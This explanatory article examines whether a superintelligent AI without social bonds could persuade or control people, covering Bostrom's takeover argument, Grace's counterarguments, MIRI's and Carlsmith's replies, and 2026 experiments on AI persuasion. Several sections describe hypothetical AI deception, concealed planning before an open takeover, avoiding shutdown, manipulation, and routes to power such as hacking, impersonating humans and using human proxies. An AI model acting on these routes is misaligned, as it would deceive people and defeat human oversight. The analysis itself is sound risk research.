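# Could a superintelligent AI without social bonds persuade or control people?

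## What it means for an AI to lack social bonds

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of thinking, including social skills. Some writers on AI risk argue that such a system could persuade, trick or threaten people into giving it power. Others reply that people's power over one another depends on trust, allies, official positions and rights, and that an AI would lack all of these, however intelligent it was.

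The worry is older than today's AI systems. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would at some stage take control, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015) reviewed the book at length in an article also titled *Superintelligence*, and found nearly all of its core ideas in earlier or contemporary writing by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Bostrom and Yudkowsky are both concerned with existential risk, the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses most of its future prospects.

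### The standard argument

Social skill enters the argument at the very start, with the definition. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and he named social skills among those fields, next to scientific creativity and general wisdom. Set out in steps, the argument then runs as follows:

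1. A superintelligence would have superhuman social skill.
2. Social skill of that order moves people: it changes what they believe and what they do.
3. Moving enough people, or the right few, gives control, which means being able to direct what people or institutions do, reliably and against resistance.
4. A misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject, would use its social skill to get that control.

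If all four hold, a misaligned superintelligence could take power largely by dealing with people.

Bostrom's definition makes the first premise true by stipulation, so the open question is whether anyone will build a system that fully meets the definition. A system could be superb at mathematics but mediocre at understanding people. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay on Bostrom's 2014 book, argues that he uses three quite different conceptions of intelligence and never discusses the definition at length. *Superintelligence 8* (2014), a reading group's summary of his sixth chapter, reports his answer to the worry about uneven abilities, which is that an AI with a few narrow skills could use them to develop others. For example, one that is very good at AI research might build its own social skills.

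The second premise is empirical and has the most direct evidence, since AI systems already out-persuade expert humans in conversation, as Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 462*. Most of the disagreement is about the third. Bostrom (2009) argued for it from human history in a short essay also called *Superintelligence*, attributing both humanity's dominance and "the complex social organization" of modern civilization to human brains. If he is right, more intelligence should also bring more of the advantages of organization. But one can also read the same history as evidence that humanity's dominance comes mostly from its organization, and that any single brain, however good, is fairly helpless outside it. The researcher Katja Grace has similarly objected that power among humans depends on much besides intelligence.

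Two further theses of Bostrom's support the fourth premise. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university seminar's reconstruction of the book, lists both. The orthogonality thesis holds that a system's cognitive abilities are largely independent of its final goals, so great intelligence does not guarantee benevolence. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off. Together they imply that a system with almost any odd goal would have a reason to want control. They don't show how likely such a system is, and Goertzel complained that people who use these arguments often talk as if showing that disaster is possible also shows that it is likely. His complaint applies to the whole chain of premises, because it is easy to slip from "could" in one premise to "would" in the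 next.

### Social manipulation as one of six abilities

Persuasion is only one part of Bostrom's picture. In the chapter that *Superintelligence 8* summarises, he picks out six "superpowers" that would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world:

| Ability | What it would be for |
| --- | --- |
| Intelligence amplification | raising its own intelligence |
| Strategizing | reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
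| Social manipulation | escaping human control, winning support, steering what people do |
| Hacking | stealing hardware, money and infrastructure; escaping human control |
| Technology research | military force, surveillance, space transport |
| Economic productivity | earning money to spend on the takeover |

Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization. An AI that beats a skilled negotiator in conversation would fall far short of that standard. To meet it, the AI would have to outdo all the world's advertisers, diplomats, preachers and campaign managers put together, including those working to expose it.

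The other five abilities could help an AI work around a lack of social bonds. For example, an AI that nobody trusts might still pay people with money it had earned or stolen. So even if the social argument failed, that alone would not refute Bostrom's wider case. The premise about power in the seminar's reconstruction covers every cognitive and physical means of bringing resources and people under control, including talking.

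The chapter also sketches how a takeover might go. Researchers build an early system, which comes to do most of the work of improving itself. It then works out a plan in secret while behaving pleasantly towards people, and acts openly only at the end. Bostrom thus expects people to be on good terms with the AI during the secret phase, rather than to fear and shun it from the beginning, so the claim that an AI "has no social bonds" needs more care than it usually gets.

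### Three things the phrase can mean

Saying that an AI lacks social bonds may mean that it has no loyalty or affection for people. Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence leaves open whether it would be conscious, so the definition doesn't imply that it would care about anyone. Among humans, affection works as a restraint. A son could probably talk his mother out of her savings more easily than a stranger could, but he usually doesn't try because he loves her. If he had the same skill and access but didn't love her, her savings would be less safe. An AI might have other restraints, such as its training or the risk of detection, but lacking affection can only make it more dangerous.

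The claim may instead mean that people feel no loyalty or affection for the AI and don't trust it. The AI would then lack one means of influence. If a mother listens to her son because he is her son, another caller who used the same words would not persuade her.

The claim may instead be that the AI has no social standing, meaning the rights, office, property and reputation that let someone act effectively in a society. An AI cannot sign a lease in its own name, sue a debtor, sit on a board or give an order that a police officer has to obey. Standing doesn't depend on affection. People answer a tax inspector's letters whether or not they like the inspector. Bostrom denies that a company is a superintelligence, because it isn't a single intellect and does many things worse than one human brain. Yet a company can own land, employ thousands of people and take a government to court. The AI in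 the standard argument has an enormous intellect but no legal existence.

Two people can agree that an AI lacks social bonds and draw opposite conclusions. One means that the AI has no loyalty to people, and expects it to betray them without hesitation. The other means that people don't trust the AI or give it any standing, and expects that nobody would follow it or take its orders. Both could be right about a particular system. But evidence for one claim isn't evidence for the other, because users may be attached to a system that feels nothing for them. The worst combination is an AI that, much like a confidence trickster, has no attachment to the people who are attached to it.

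The three lacks are also likely to last for different lengths of time. Trust can grow with use, as Bostrom assumes in his account of the secret phase. Standing is harder to acquire because it depends on laws and other people's recognition, but an AI may be able to borrow it through a human proxy. This person acts on the AI's behalf, knowingly or not, for example by signing a lease. But the standard argument includes no reason for a misaligned AI to become fond of anyone.

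### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

How much an AI's lack of social bonds matters depends on how it tries to influence people. Persuasion, in the broad sense, is changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) uses the word similarly, to mean using language to get people "to do, believe, or say particular things". Persuasion can be honest or dishonest. For example, a neighbour who gets someone to take an earlier train by pointing out that it avoids a change of trains has persuaded them.

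Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving them good reasons. For example, a seller who invents a rival buyer to hurry a customer along is manipulating the customer. This definition is close to one that the philosopher Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978. Philosophers do not agree on an exact definition, and some think that none will ever cover every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts the main accounts into those that treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in politics*, treats manipulation as a form of power and finds it both important and difficult to distinguish it from persuasion, coercion and physical force.

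The Stanford Encyclopedia entry opens with an example in which Irving wants Tonya to do one thing, she plans to do another, and good reasons haven't changed her mind. The entry lists ten tactics he might try. Only one plainly requires an existing bond between them, which is threatening to withdraw a friendship she values. Charming her would create a bond, and warning her that her friends will reject her relies on her bonds with other people. He can also exaggerate the advantages of his plan or play on her existing fears, as long as she listens and finds him somewhat credible. An AI that nobody cared for could still use most of these tactics.

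Standing matters more in another of the entry's examples, which comes from the bioethicists Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King. A doctor makes clear to a patient that refusing a drug will upset the doctor. The patient is still unconvinced but takes the drug to keep the relationship good. The pressure comes from the doctor's role and authority, so a passer-by who expressed the same displeasure would have no effect.

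Coercion is getting someone to act by threatening to make them worse off if they refuse. Kiener's encyclopedia article *Coercion* takes the robber's "Your money or your life" as the standard example. It contrasts a threat with an offer, such as wages for work, which proposes to make the other person better off if they agree. Most of the theorists Kiener discusses hold that only threats coerce, though some make exceptions for offers to people with no tolerable alternative. He also separates coercion by threat from physical coercion, such as pushing or imprisoning someone, which an AI confined to text could not carry out itself. According to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, coercion interferes with a person's options, while manipulation leaves those options as they were and corrupts the way the person chooses among them.

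Of the three, coercion depends least on a relationship. A robber needs neither the victim's affection nor a position of authority, but the victim must believe the threat. Kiener describes a victim who thinks the gun is fake and hands over the money out of pity. On the usual view, this is not coercion. An AI making threats would likewise have to convince its target that it could carry them out.

### From a changed opinion to control of a society

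The word "control" in the standard argument hides a wide range of outcomes. It helps to arrange them as a ladder:

1. **Shifting an opinion.** Someone gives a different answer to a question about, say, a tax, and need do nothing about it.
2. **Getting one costly act.** Someone hands over money, breaks a rule or takes a personal risk, once.
3. **Directing a person over time.** Someone keeps following instructions for weeks or years, through doubts and despite friends who object.
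4. **Directing an institution.** A company, ministry or army does what the AI wants, even when individual members disagree or leave.
5. **Controlling a society.** The AI can direct the main institutions of a country, or of the world, and can defeat organized attempts to stop it.

The second premise of the standard argument needs only the lower rungs, but the conclusion needs the top one, and evidence from one rung carries over to the next only with further argument. Opinions are easy to change because changing one usually has no consequences for the person who holds it. The gap between directing a person and directing an institution is probably larger, since an institution has procedures, records, rival factions and people whose job is to refuse improper requests, and it can replace a member who starts behaving strangely. In political theory, *On the concept of political manipulation* likewise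 treats the manipulation of individuals separately from that of committees, institutions and states. Social bonds are also likely to matter more on the higher rungs, since a stranger can change someone's mind about a tax in ten minutes, but few strangers can get a ministry to obey them for a year.

Since 2002, people have also run role-played tests in which one person plays a confined AI and tries, by text chat, to persuade another to let it out. Yudkowsky, who played the AI in the first of them, won three of his five tests. He never published the transcripts, and he calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". His suggested rules assume that a lone gatekeeper has both the power and the recognised right to release the AI, and they do not allow the gatekeeper to bring in a committee, so even a win reaches only the second rung.

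## Whether intelligence brings power without allies or standing

Katja Grace (2022), a researcher at AI Impacts, makes the fullest case against the claim that social skill leads to control. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, she breaks the argument for existential risk into three claims: superhuman AI systems will pursue goals, those goals will be bad for people, and the systems will be capable enough to take control of the future. She uses her points about social position to dispute the third claim. By "superhuman" she means somewhat more capable than the most capable human, a much lower standard than Bostrom's superintelligence.

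### Alice and Bob

Introductions to AI risk often share Bostrom's view that humanity owes its dominance to its brains, and conclude that something more intelligent would dominate humans. Grace thinks this view is wrong about the source of human power. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, a person of average intelligence in present-day America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans, as well as furniture, electronics and information. Grace attributes Bob's far greater power to the knowledge and tools that earlier people passed down to him, and to better coordination. Alice might attend an occasional meeting of several tribes, whereas Bob has banks and the internet.

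The example shows that what a society has built up can outweigh a large difference in intelligence. It doesn't show how much intelligence helps someone among people in the same society, so Grace adds that geniuses today live much like everyone else. Someone twice as smart as any other person would get a larger share of the technology that anyone can buy, not technology twice as good. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

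On this view, an AI with human-level intelligence and nothing else would do little better than Alice. It would also need access to a society's knowledge and a place in that society. It may well get the knowledge by reading, but other people have to grant it the place. Grace says a person's power varies enormously with their role, relationships and rights, such as whether they have a job, whether anyone listens to them, and whether they are a citizen or the president. People could decline to give an AI any of these. Even a hard-working AI might gain little, because its owners would collect the money. A human copywriter can save part of her wages and later hire a lawyer or run for office. An AI that wrote the same advertisements would have no savings, though Grace notes that it might slip in wording that served its own goals.

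Her list of sources of power other than intelligence includes money, social standing, allies, evident trustworthiness and freedom from discrimination. An AI isn't guaranteed any of these, and employers have a particular reason to distrust AI workers because they can't check what the systems value. Allies and trust are bonds that people have toward the AI, while money and equal treatment are part of its standing. The list doesn't include the AI's own affection for people.

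The argument for AI risk assumes that a more intelligent agent will eventually overtake a less intelligent one that starts with more money and more allies. Grace knows of no theoretical reason to expect this.

### Evidence from people and other species

As empirical evidence, Grace lists cases in which the more intelligent party did not take over. Elephants do not rule gnats. MENSA, a society for people with very high IQ scores, isn't a major force in the world. Elected representatives are apparently only slightly smarter than average. People with an IQ of 130 apparently earn "very roughly" $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Grace also observes that many people who become rich and famous through their minds, such as comedians and songwriters, do so by displaying their ability. Engineers and scientists, who use their ability to make decisions about the world, less often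 become extremely rich.

The income figure is weak evidence about superintelligence. An IQ of 130 is two standard deviations above the average of 100, so about one person in 44 scores higher. In a country of 340 million, that is more than seven million people, who compete with one another for the same jobs and offices. We can infer little from their modest advantage about a single system that had no equal. It would also be meaningless to extrapolate the income gap, which is $200 to $617 a year for each IQ point, to an AI, because an IQ score only ranks a person among other people. IQ tests don't measure social skill either, so a fairer test would follow the most persuasive people rather than the highest scorers.

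Perhaps people differ too little in intelligence for comparisons between them to show much about a superintelligence. In his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), Scott Alexander first imagines a scale of intelligence with chimpanzees at 30, a "village idiot" at 60, the average person at 100 and Einstein at 200. He then argues that evolution points to a different spacing, because chimpanzees took about fifty million years to evolve from the first rat-like creatures, humans took only about five million more, and the step from an average person to Einstein took no evolution at all. His revised scale puts chimpanzees at 60, the average person at 98 and Einstein at 100. These numbers are illustrations rather than measurements, but if the revised spacing is about right, Einstein is only two points above the average person, and we can learn almost nothing about a mind at 200 by comparing them.

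Grace uses chess to answer this worry. The best and worst human players differ by about 2,000 points on the Elo rating scale. An amateur is perhaps 400 to 2,800 points above someone who moves at random, according to guesses she found online. The range of human skill is therefore wide even compared with the gap between amateurs and random play. Computers took about four decades to cross the human range, from amateur level in the 1950s to beating the world champion in 1997.

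Elo ratings also predict results. If two players' ratings differ by D, the stronger player's expected score per game is 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)). For a difference of 2,000 points, that is 0.99999, so the weaker player could expect about one point from 100,000 games. If the pursuit of power worked like chess, and people differed as much in their talent for it, the most talented would already beat everyone else nearly every time. They don't, which supports Grace's argument in the case of humans. But her comparison covers only abilities within and below the human range, and the dispute about superintelligence concerns abilities above it.

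Comparisons between species involve larger gaps in intelligence, but the evidence from them is mixed. Alexander points out that lions are bigger, stronger and faster than people, yet people keep them in zoos. Joe Carlsmith (2021) defends the worry about misaligned AI in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, though he calls the argument from human dominance "suggestive, but far from airtight". He notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. He adds that a single human without help or education would probably fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. The comparison between elephants and gnats is weaker evidence than it looks, since an elephant would gain nothing from ruling gnats and has never tried.

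### What Grace concedes

Grace concedes that the mistake about individual intelligence may make little difference to the outcome, because her best guess is that AI systems will easily do better than people at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at coordinating with one another. Her one reservation is that some knowledge isn't written down, so an AI that only read the internet would miss it. The owner of a factory, for example, benefits from the thinking that went into its design without being able to state it.

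Her conclusions are also about systems with roughly human-level or somewhat greater abilities. She expects that such systems would not destroy the world at once or gather power as easily as people imagine. She accepts that more powerful systems might eventually take control if nothing else changed. The total amount of thinking the systems do matters too. Systems that together were slightly more capable than von Neumann probably could not take over the world, but systems that together matched a million present-day civilizations probably could. She considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern and rejects only the view that disaster is overwhelmingly likely.

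These concessions weaken the part of her argument about knowledge more than the part about rights and roles, because an AI can read a library without anyone's permission but can't get a vote or a seat on a board by reading.

### Cats and emus

Maciej Cegłowski (2016), a web developer, had made a similar point in a Zagreb talk also titled *Superintelligence*. He complained that people who worry about AI treat intelligence as a property of single minds, when it is spread across a whole civilization. He said that Intel's best chip designers, stranded on a desert island, would need centuries before they could make microchips again.

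Cegłowski also uses examples with animals to argue that intelligence doesn't guarantee control. He imagines the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was severely disabled, trying to get his cat into a carrier. However much Hawking knew about feline behaviour, he couldn't make an unwilling cat go in. Cegłowski compares this to an AI on a server, which would have to talk to people to get what it wanted. Albert Einstein, whom Cegłowski describes as burly, could have tried to push his own cat into a carrier, but he would have been relying on strength rather than intelligence. Even organized groups can fail. In Cegłowski's comic retelling, Australian troops with machine guns set out in the 1930s to massacre the emus that were troubling farmers, but the birds scattered, avoided pitched battles and won.

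These examples refute the claim that the more intelligent party always controls the less intelligent one, but they don't transfer well to an AI that deals with people. *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, points out that people act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning. Someone with only a text channel can therefore persuade, hire or blackmail a person, but not a cat. Hawking could also have asked a visitor to lift the cat into the carrier. According to MIRI, an AI could similarly hire someone through an online marketplace for odd jobs.

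Language also helps people resist persuasion, because they can check a stranger's story, compare notes and warn one another, which cats can't do. And a visitor would have had reasons to do Hawking a favour that don't apply to an unknown account on the internet.

MIRI responds to the emu example by arguing that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent and adaptable side. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control. That seems right as a long-run tendency, although people haven't eliminated rats. The argument also assumes that the smarter side gets to try again, but people who caught an AI in a clumsy first attempt might switch it off.

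### Copies, ribosomes and later systems

MIRI's answer to the desert island is that an AI could bring its own society. It suggests picturing "an Einstein per blade" (a blade is one slim computer in a rack), with whole villages of Einsteins in a single rack, rather than one colossal Einstein in a server farm. When one copy learns something, the others can quickly learn it too, and more hardware means more copies without any recruiting. This is a good reply to the point about shared knowledge, and Grace largely accepts it. It also gives the AI allies of a kind. But copying a system that has no rights doesn't give it any, so none of the copies can open a bank account in its own name.

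Copies of one AI might be much better conspirators than people. A modern platoon could probably have beaten a sixteenth-century army, but no platoon can take over a modern state, because the other soldiers have modern weapons too. So coup leaders have to win over a large part of the army, and they can't easily trust one another, since each has shown a willingness to break an oath. Copies of one AI could trust one another if they shared a goal and knew that they did. They would still have to deal with everyone else, including people with capable AI systems of their own.

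Nate Soares, who led MIRI when Grace's essay appeared, replied to her briefly on Twitter. On whether AI could overpower humanity, he wrote only that "ribosomes show that cognition-bound superpowers exist". Ribosomes are structures in living cells that build proteins from genetic instructions. His point seems to be that powerful molecular machines are possible, that people can't yet design their own mainly because they don't understand enough, and that a mind with that understanding would gain enormous power whatever its social position. If he is right, the AI could skip much of the slow work of winning people over. However, ribosomes evolved without anyone designing them, so they show that such machines can exist, but not that thought alone is enough to make them. Somebody would also have to build the first one, and as Carlsmith notes, some kinds of science need laboratories, workers and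 physical experiments.

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, think that many of Grace's objections disappear under a slightly different version of the argument. In this version, the first system above human level need not be able to take over. People will keep building more capable systems, because they want to achieve harder and harder things, until some system could overpower humanity. Most of what Grace says about early systems could then be true, and the danger would come from later ones. But the level of ability required also changes. Institutions may learn to control AI, and may use some AI systems to watch others, so a system that could have overpowered the world of 2022 might fail a decade later. Whether these defences keep up depends on how fast AI systems improve.

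Another of Grace's arguments concerns companies. Large companies pursue goals, seek power and do things far beyond any individual, so the argument for AI risk seems to prove that they will take over too. Yet people have mostly kept them under control, even though companies have the legal standing that an AI lacks. Jenner and Treutlein reply that companies consist of limited numbers of imperfectly coordinated people and can't increase their abilities as far as AI systems could. Even so, the example of companies suggests that legal standing alone does not bring control either.

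One reader of Grace's essay pointed out that keeping capable AI systems without standing would also take a lot of work. The law would have to stop them from holding wealth, for example in cryptocurrencies. Somebody would have to find out if a powerful person was acting for an AI, whether under blackmail or out of conviction. The rules would have to hold in every country, even though many people could make money by breaking them.

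### How capability could turn into power

Alexander considers the objection that one superintelligence among people might be like one human among lions, who would be torn to pieces. He replies that the human among lions has nothing to work with, whereas the AI would have all of human civilization to manipulate, socially and technologically. He argues that persuasion is a skill like any other, and that "charming sociopaths" win friends and followers without normal human feelings.

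His best example is Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin. Nakamoto posted a design for the currency to an internet forum, kept a store of the coins, and became a multibillionaire when other people adopted it, all without a known face, office or family. Nakamoto needed little trust because anyone with the skill could check the design. An AI that produced good inventions might profit in the same way. But having a fortune is not the same as controlling people, and the coins are valuable only as long as other people accept them. Nakamoto is also one success among the many people who have posted ideas to forums.

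Carlsmith gives the most careful account of how ability leads to power. He assumes only systems that make plans, understand what power would do for them, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as persuasion, research or military strategy. This is less than superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. He then lists ways such a system might gain power. The table pairs some of them with what an AI without standing would still need from people. The last column is an inference, not part of his list.

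| Means | What the AI might do | What it would still need from people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money | steal, invest, sell goods and services | buyers, and banks that do not freeze the funds |
| Human labour | pay, promise, persuade, threaten | workers who believe the promise or the threat |
| Social influence | steer public debate, lobby, support a candidate | an audience, and go-betweens whom officials will meet |
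| Computing power | hack, rent or buy machines | owners who do not notice or do not mind |
| Secrecy | use a shell company, pose as a human | officials and business partners who do not check closely |
| Coordination | share information among copies | very little, once the copies have machines to run on |

Most of the requirements in the last column involve fairly little personal connection. A bank doesn't have to like its customers, and a freelancer may never meet the client. This is why MIRI could say that an internet connection is enough to trade stocks, hire employees and rent computers. But each of those transactions requires an account that belongs to someone, and an AI with no legal identity would have to borrow or fake one.

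Carlsmith warns that the move from seeking power to getting and keeping it is "non-trivial". An AI that outperformed the best individual workers might still lose to the best human organizations, especially if those had good technology. He expects that people would notice and correct many failures. For example, if a laboratory saw that its system had tried to open a Bitcoin wallet, it could shut the system down. He first put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, and in 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. These are personal estimates, but they show that someone can take the danger seriously and still think an AI's success is far from assured.

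The thought experiment about usefulness in Carlsmith's report bears most directly on Grace's objection, although he wrote it before her essay appeared. In it, scientists breed chimpanzees far more intelligent than people, keep them in a laboratory, and reward them with food and entertainment for solving problems. The chimpanzees can design vaccines, win elections for their clients and plan military campaigns. They don't care about being helpful, and would seize power if that brought them more food. Carlsmith thinks people would find it harder and harder to resist using them, even if they knew the risk. Candidates who refused the chimpanzees' advice would lose to those who took it. The chimpanzees would gain real influence without being given rights, and perhaps without being liked.

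Grace writes that humans may choose not to give AI systems much of a place in society. The chimpanzees show why that choice may be hard to stick to when many people make it separately and each has something to gain. Alexander likewise argues that if people lock a superintelligence in a cave and never use its answers, they have built it for nothing, but if they mass-produce the cancer drug it designs, it has begun to affect the world.

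### Replies from 2025 and 2026

Some later writers assume the disputed step. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) stipulates that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-like abilities, can disempower humanity. The stipulation is reasonable in a paper about which dangers follow if the AI is or isn't aligned, but it doesn't answer Grace. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports a stronger claim from people who fear superintelligence, that it would know exactly which words make people do what it wants, so merely letting it send emails would give it vast power. That claim is itself in dispute, because Grace raises the possibility that human behaviour can't be manipulated very far beyond what people have already explored, although she guesses that AI has a lot of room to surpass people in the areas that matter.

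In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) respond to an argument by Blake Richards and others that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity, chips and data centres, and would preserve humanity much as people preserve the plants that make their oxygen. Richards and others argue that this dependence would let people step in at several points before the AI became independent. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence would probably find ways to get resources without human help. It could make money on financial markets, shape opinion with persuasive posts, impersonate people and break into computer networks. Only breaking into networks works without people's cooperation. A trader needs a broker, and a persuasive post needs readers who act on it. But nobody would have to cooperate knowingly, so people would be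 less likely to recognize when to step in.

Critics have also focused on motive. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that one must show both that power would be useful to an AI and that the AI would care so little about the consequences that it would accept the complete disempowerment of humanity to get it. This objection is separate from Grace's, since an AI could have either the desire for power or the ability to get it without the other.

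### Where an AI's standing could come from

Grace's objection shows that the standard argument is missing a step. Intelligence does not by itself give an AI standing, so an AI that wanted power over a society would have to acquire standing or borrow it from someone who had it. How it could do so is an easier question to answer than whether intelligence is powerful in general.

Legislators could openly grant an AI legal personality, as they have done for companies. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on superintelligence and legal personality, argues that if intelligence stops being uniquely human, legal systems built on that uniqueness will need to be reinterpreted. An AI could also campaign for rights. Grace imagines a future in which AI systems own nothing, can't vote and meet suspicion everywhere, but speak so movingly about their suffering as an oppressed minority that people are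 constantly tempted to hand them power. In her scenario, people resist mainly because they understand what the systems are trying to achieve. Carlsmith also expects such systems to have reason to appeal to people's conscience whether or not their complaints are justified, and he thinks some would be.

Standing might also build up without a campaign for it or a decision to grant it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes accumulated delegation, in which each decision to hand something over is reasonable but together the decisions weaken the institutions through which people challenge and revise what is done in their name. People delegate routinely and usually keep the ability to change the goals, the rules and who is in charge. A finance ministry might ask an AI to check its budget, then to draft it, and later to answer parliament's questions about it. The AI would hold no official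 position and the minister would still sign the budget, but after some years there might be nobody at the ministry who could write one without the AI.

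## AI against expert human persuaders in text conversations

Researchers can test the second premise of the standard argument, that great social skill moves people, on existing AI systems. Because participants usually have no history with the system they talk to, these experiments also show how much an AI can achieve without social bonds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with skilled, well-paid human persuaders and found, as Clark reported, that the AI systems were more persuasive. Most of the researchers work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people.

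### How the contest worked

In the first three experiments, each participant first rated how strongly they agreed with a stance on a British policy issue, on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then paired them at random with either an AI or a human persuader who was online. The two alternated text messages, typically for six turns and 14 minutes, and the participant rated the stance again. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI.

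Ratings can drift for reasons other than persuasion, so a control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic between its two ratings. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final ratings between people who had talked with a persuader and the control group, adjusting for first ratings and the issue. An effect of 5 percentage points (pp) therefore means that average agreement ended up 5 points higher on the 100-point scale than it would have without the attempt, not that 5% of people changed sides.

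The human persuaders came from four groups. The random laypeople were ordinary users of Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. To find talented persuaders, the researchers held a four-round tournament among 1,154 Prolific users and invited roughly the best tenth to compete against AI. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters voted for the policy stances they expected to argue best, and this vote decided the ten stances that everyone argued for. The professional canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

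In the three skilled groups, the four best persuaders won prizes of £250 to £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, equal to £15 times the ratio of their effectiveness to the AI's. Someone two-thirds as effective as the AI would have earned an extra £10 per conversation.

| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect above control | AI's lead |
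| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | none | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | about 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8 hours of paid research, 5 practice conversations | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |

In every row, the last two columns add up to the AI's own effect, about 13 percentage points. No individual human seems to have been more persuasive than the AI. In the first two experiments, the best human, a debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's. A few people had higher raw scores than the AI, but no more than would be expected by chance. Among participants who initially opposed a stance, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different human groups.

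### Speed, length and the number of claims

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the human debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Over a whole conversation, the AI wrote roughly 1,900 words and a debater wrote fewer than 300.

The researchers tried to close the gap by inviting the debaters back for training, and 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI, read the AI's instructions, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 pp, which could easily be chance. The AI still led them by 4.1 pp.

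Slowing the AI down reduced its advantage much more. In the same experiment, some participants talked to an AI that took about 92 seconds over each reply and wrote about 55 words. Its lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 percentage points (margin of error about ±1.7). These conversations had as many turns as those with the full-speed AI, so shorter conversations can't explain why the lead disappeared.

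Hackenburg and colleagues think that the extra words mattered because of the claims in them. They counted checkable claims, such as statistics, and found that the full-speed AI made about 37 per conversation and the slowed AI about 12. Participants rated the slowed AI nearly 12 points lower out of 100 on both the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned from it. Their ratings of how well it understood them fell by only about half as much, and they found it more human than the full-speed AI. Across 13 sets of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

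Nobody yet knows why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little to the effect, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular reader. People might also treat a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims in it.

This claim-density explanation fits the coached debaters less well. Coaching raised their number of claims per conversation by about 1.6, or 54%, which implies an increase from about 3 to about 4.6. They therefore did as well as the slowed AI while making fewer than half as many claims. Either good debaters' individual claims are more persuasive, or something else about their messages also persuades people. The slowdown changed the length, timing and content of the AI's messages all at once, so it can't show which mattered most.

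The claims did not have to be accurate. Counting only the accurate ones explained 75% of the variation, compared with 89% for all claims. Participants were also bad at noticing errors. Their sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner wrote was false. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* quotes Tom Stafford, a psychologist at the University of Sheffield, on the first version of these results, published in June 2026. He called the success of fact-based persuasion "good news for human reasonableness". He has a point, since people responded to what looked like evidence, but this protects them only if they can tell good evidence from bad, which these participants mostly couldn't do.

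### Earlier tests of the same explanation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 AI models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain, giving the models one of several strategies. Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two other strategies did worse than the plain instruction: "deep canvassing", a technique human campaigners use that relies on sympathetic listening, and recasting the argument in terms of the listener's moral values. Giving the AI personal information about the participant added less than 1 percentage point.

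These results bear on the question of social bonds because people usually build rapport with strangers through listening, shared values and personal attention, and the AI gained little from any of them. Human persuaders in the 2026 experiments were also no more persuasive when they relied mainly on stories, values or open questions than when they relied on facts. Personal knowledge looked more useful in an earlier experiment with 900 participants, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. An AI that knew its opponent's age, politics and similar details was the more persuasive side in 64.4% of debates, excluding ties. But its human opponents were ordinary participants, so the figure partly reflects weak competition.

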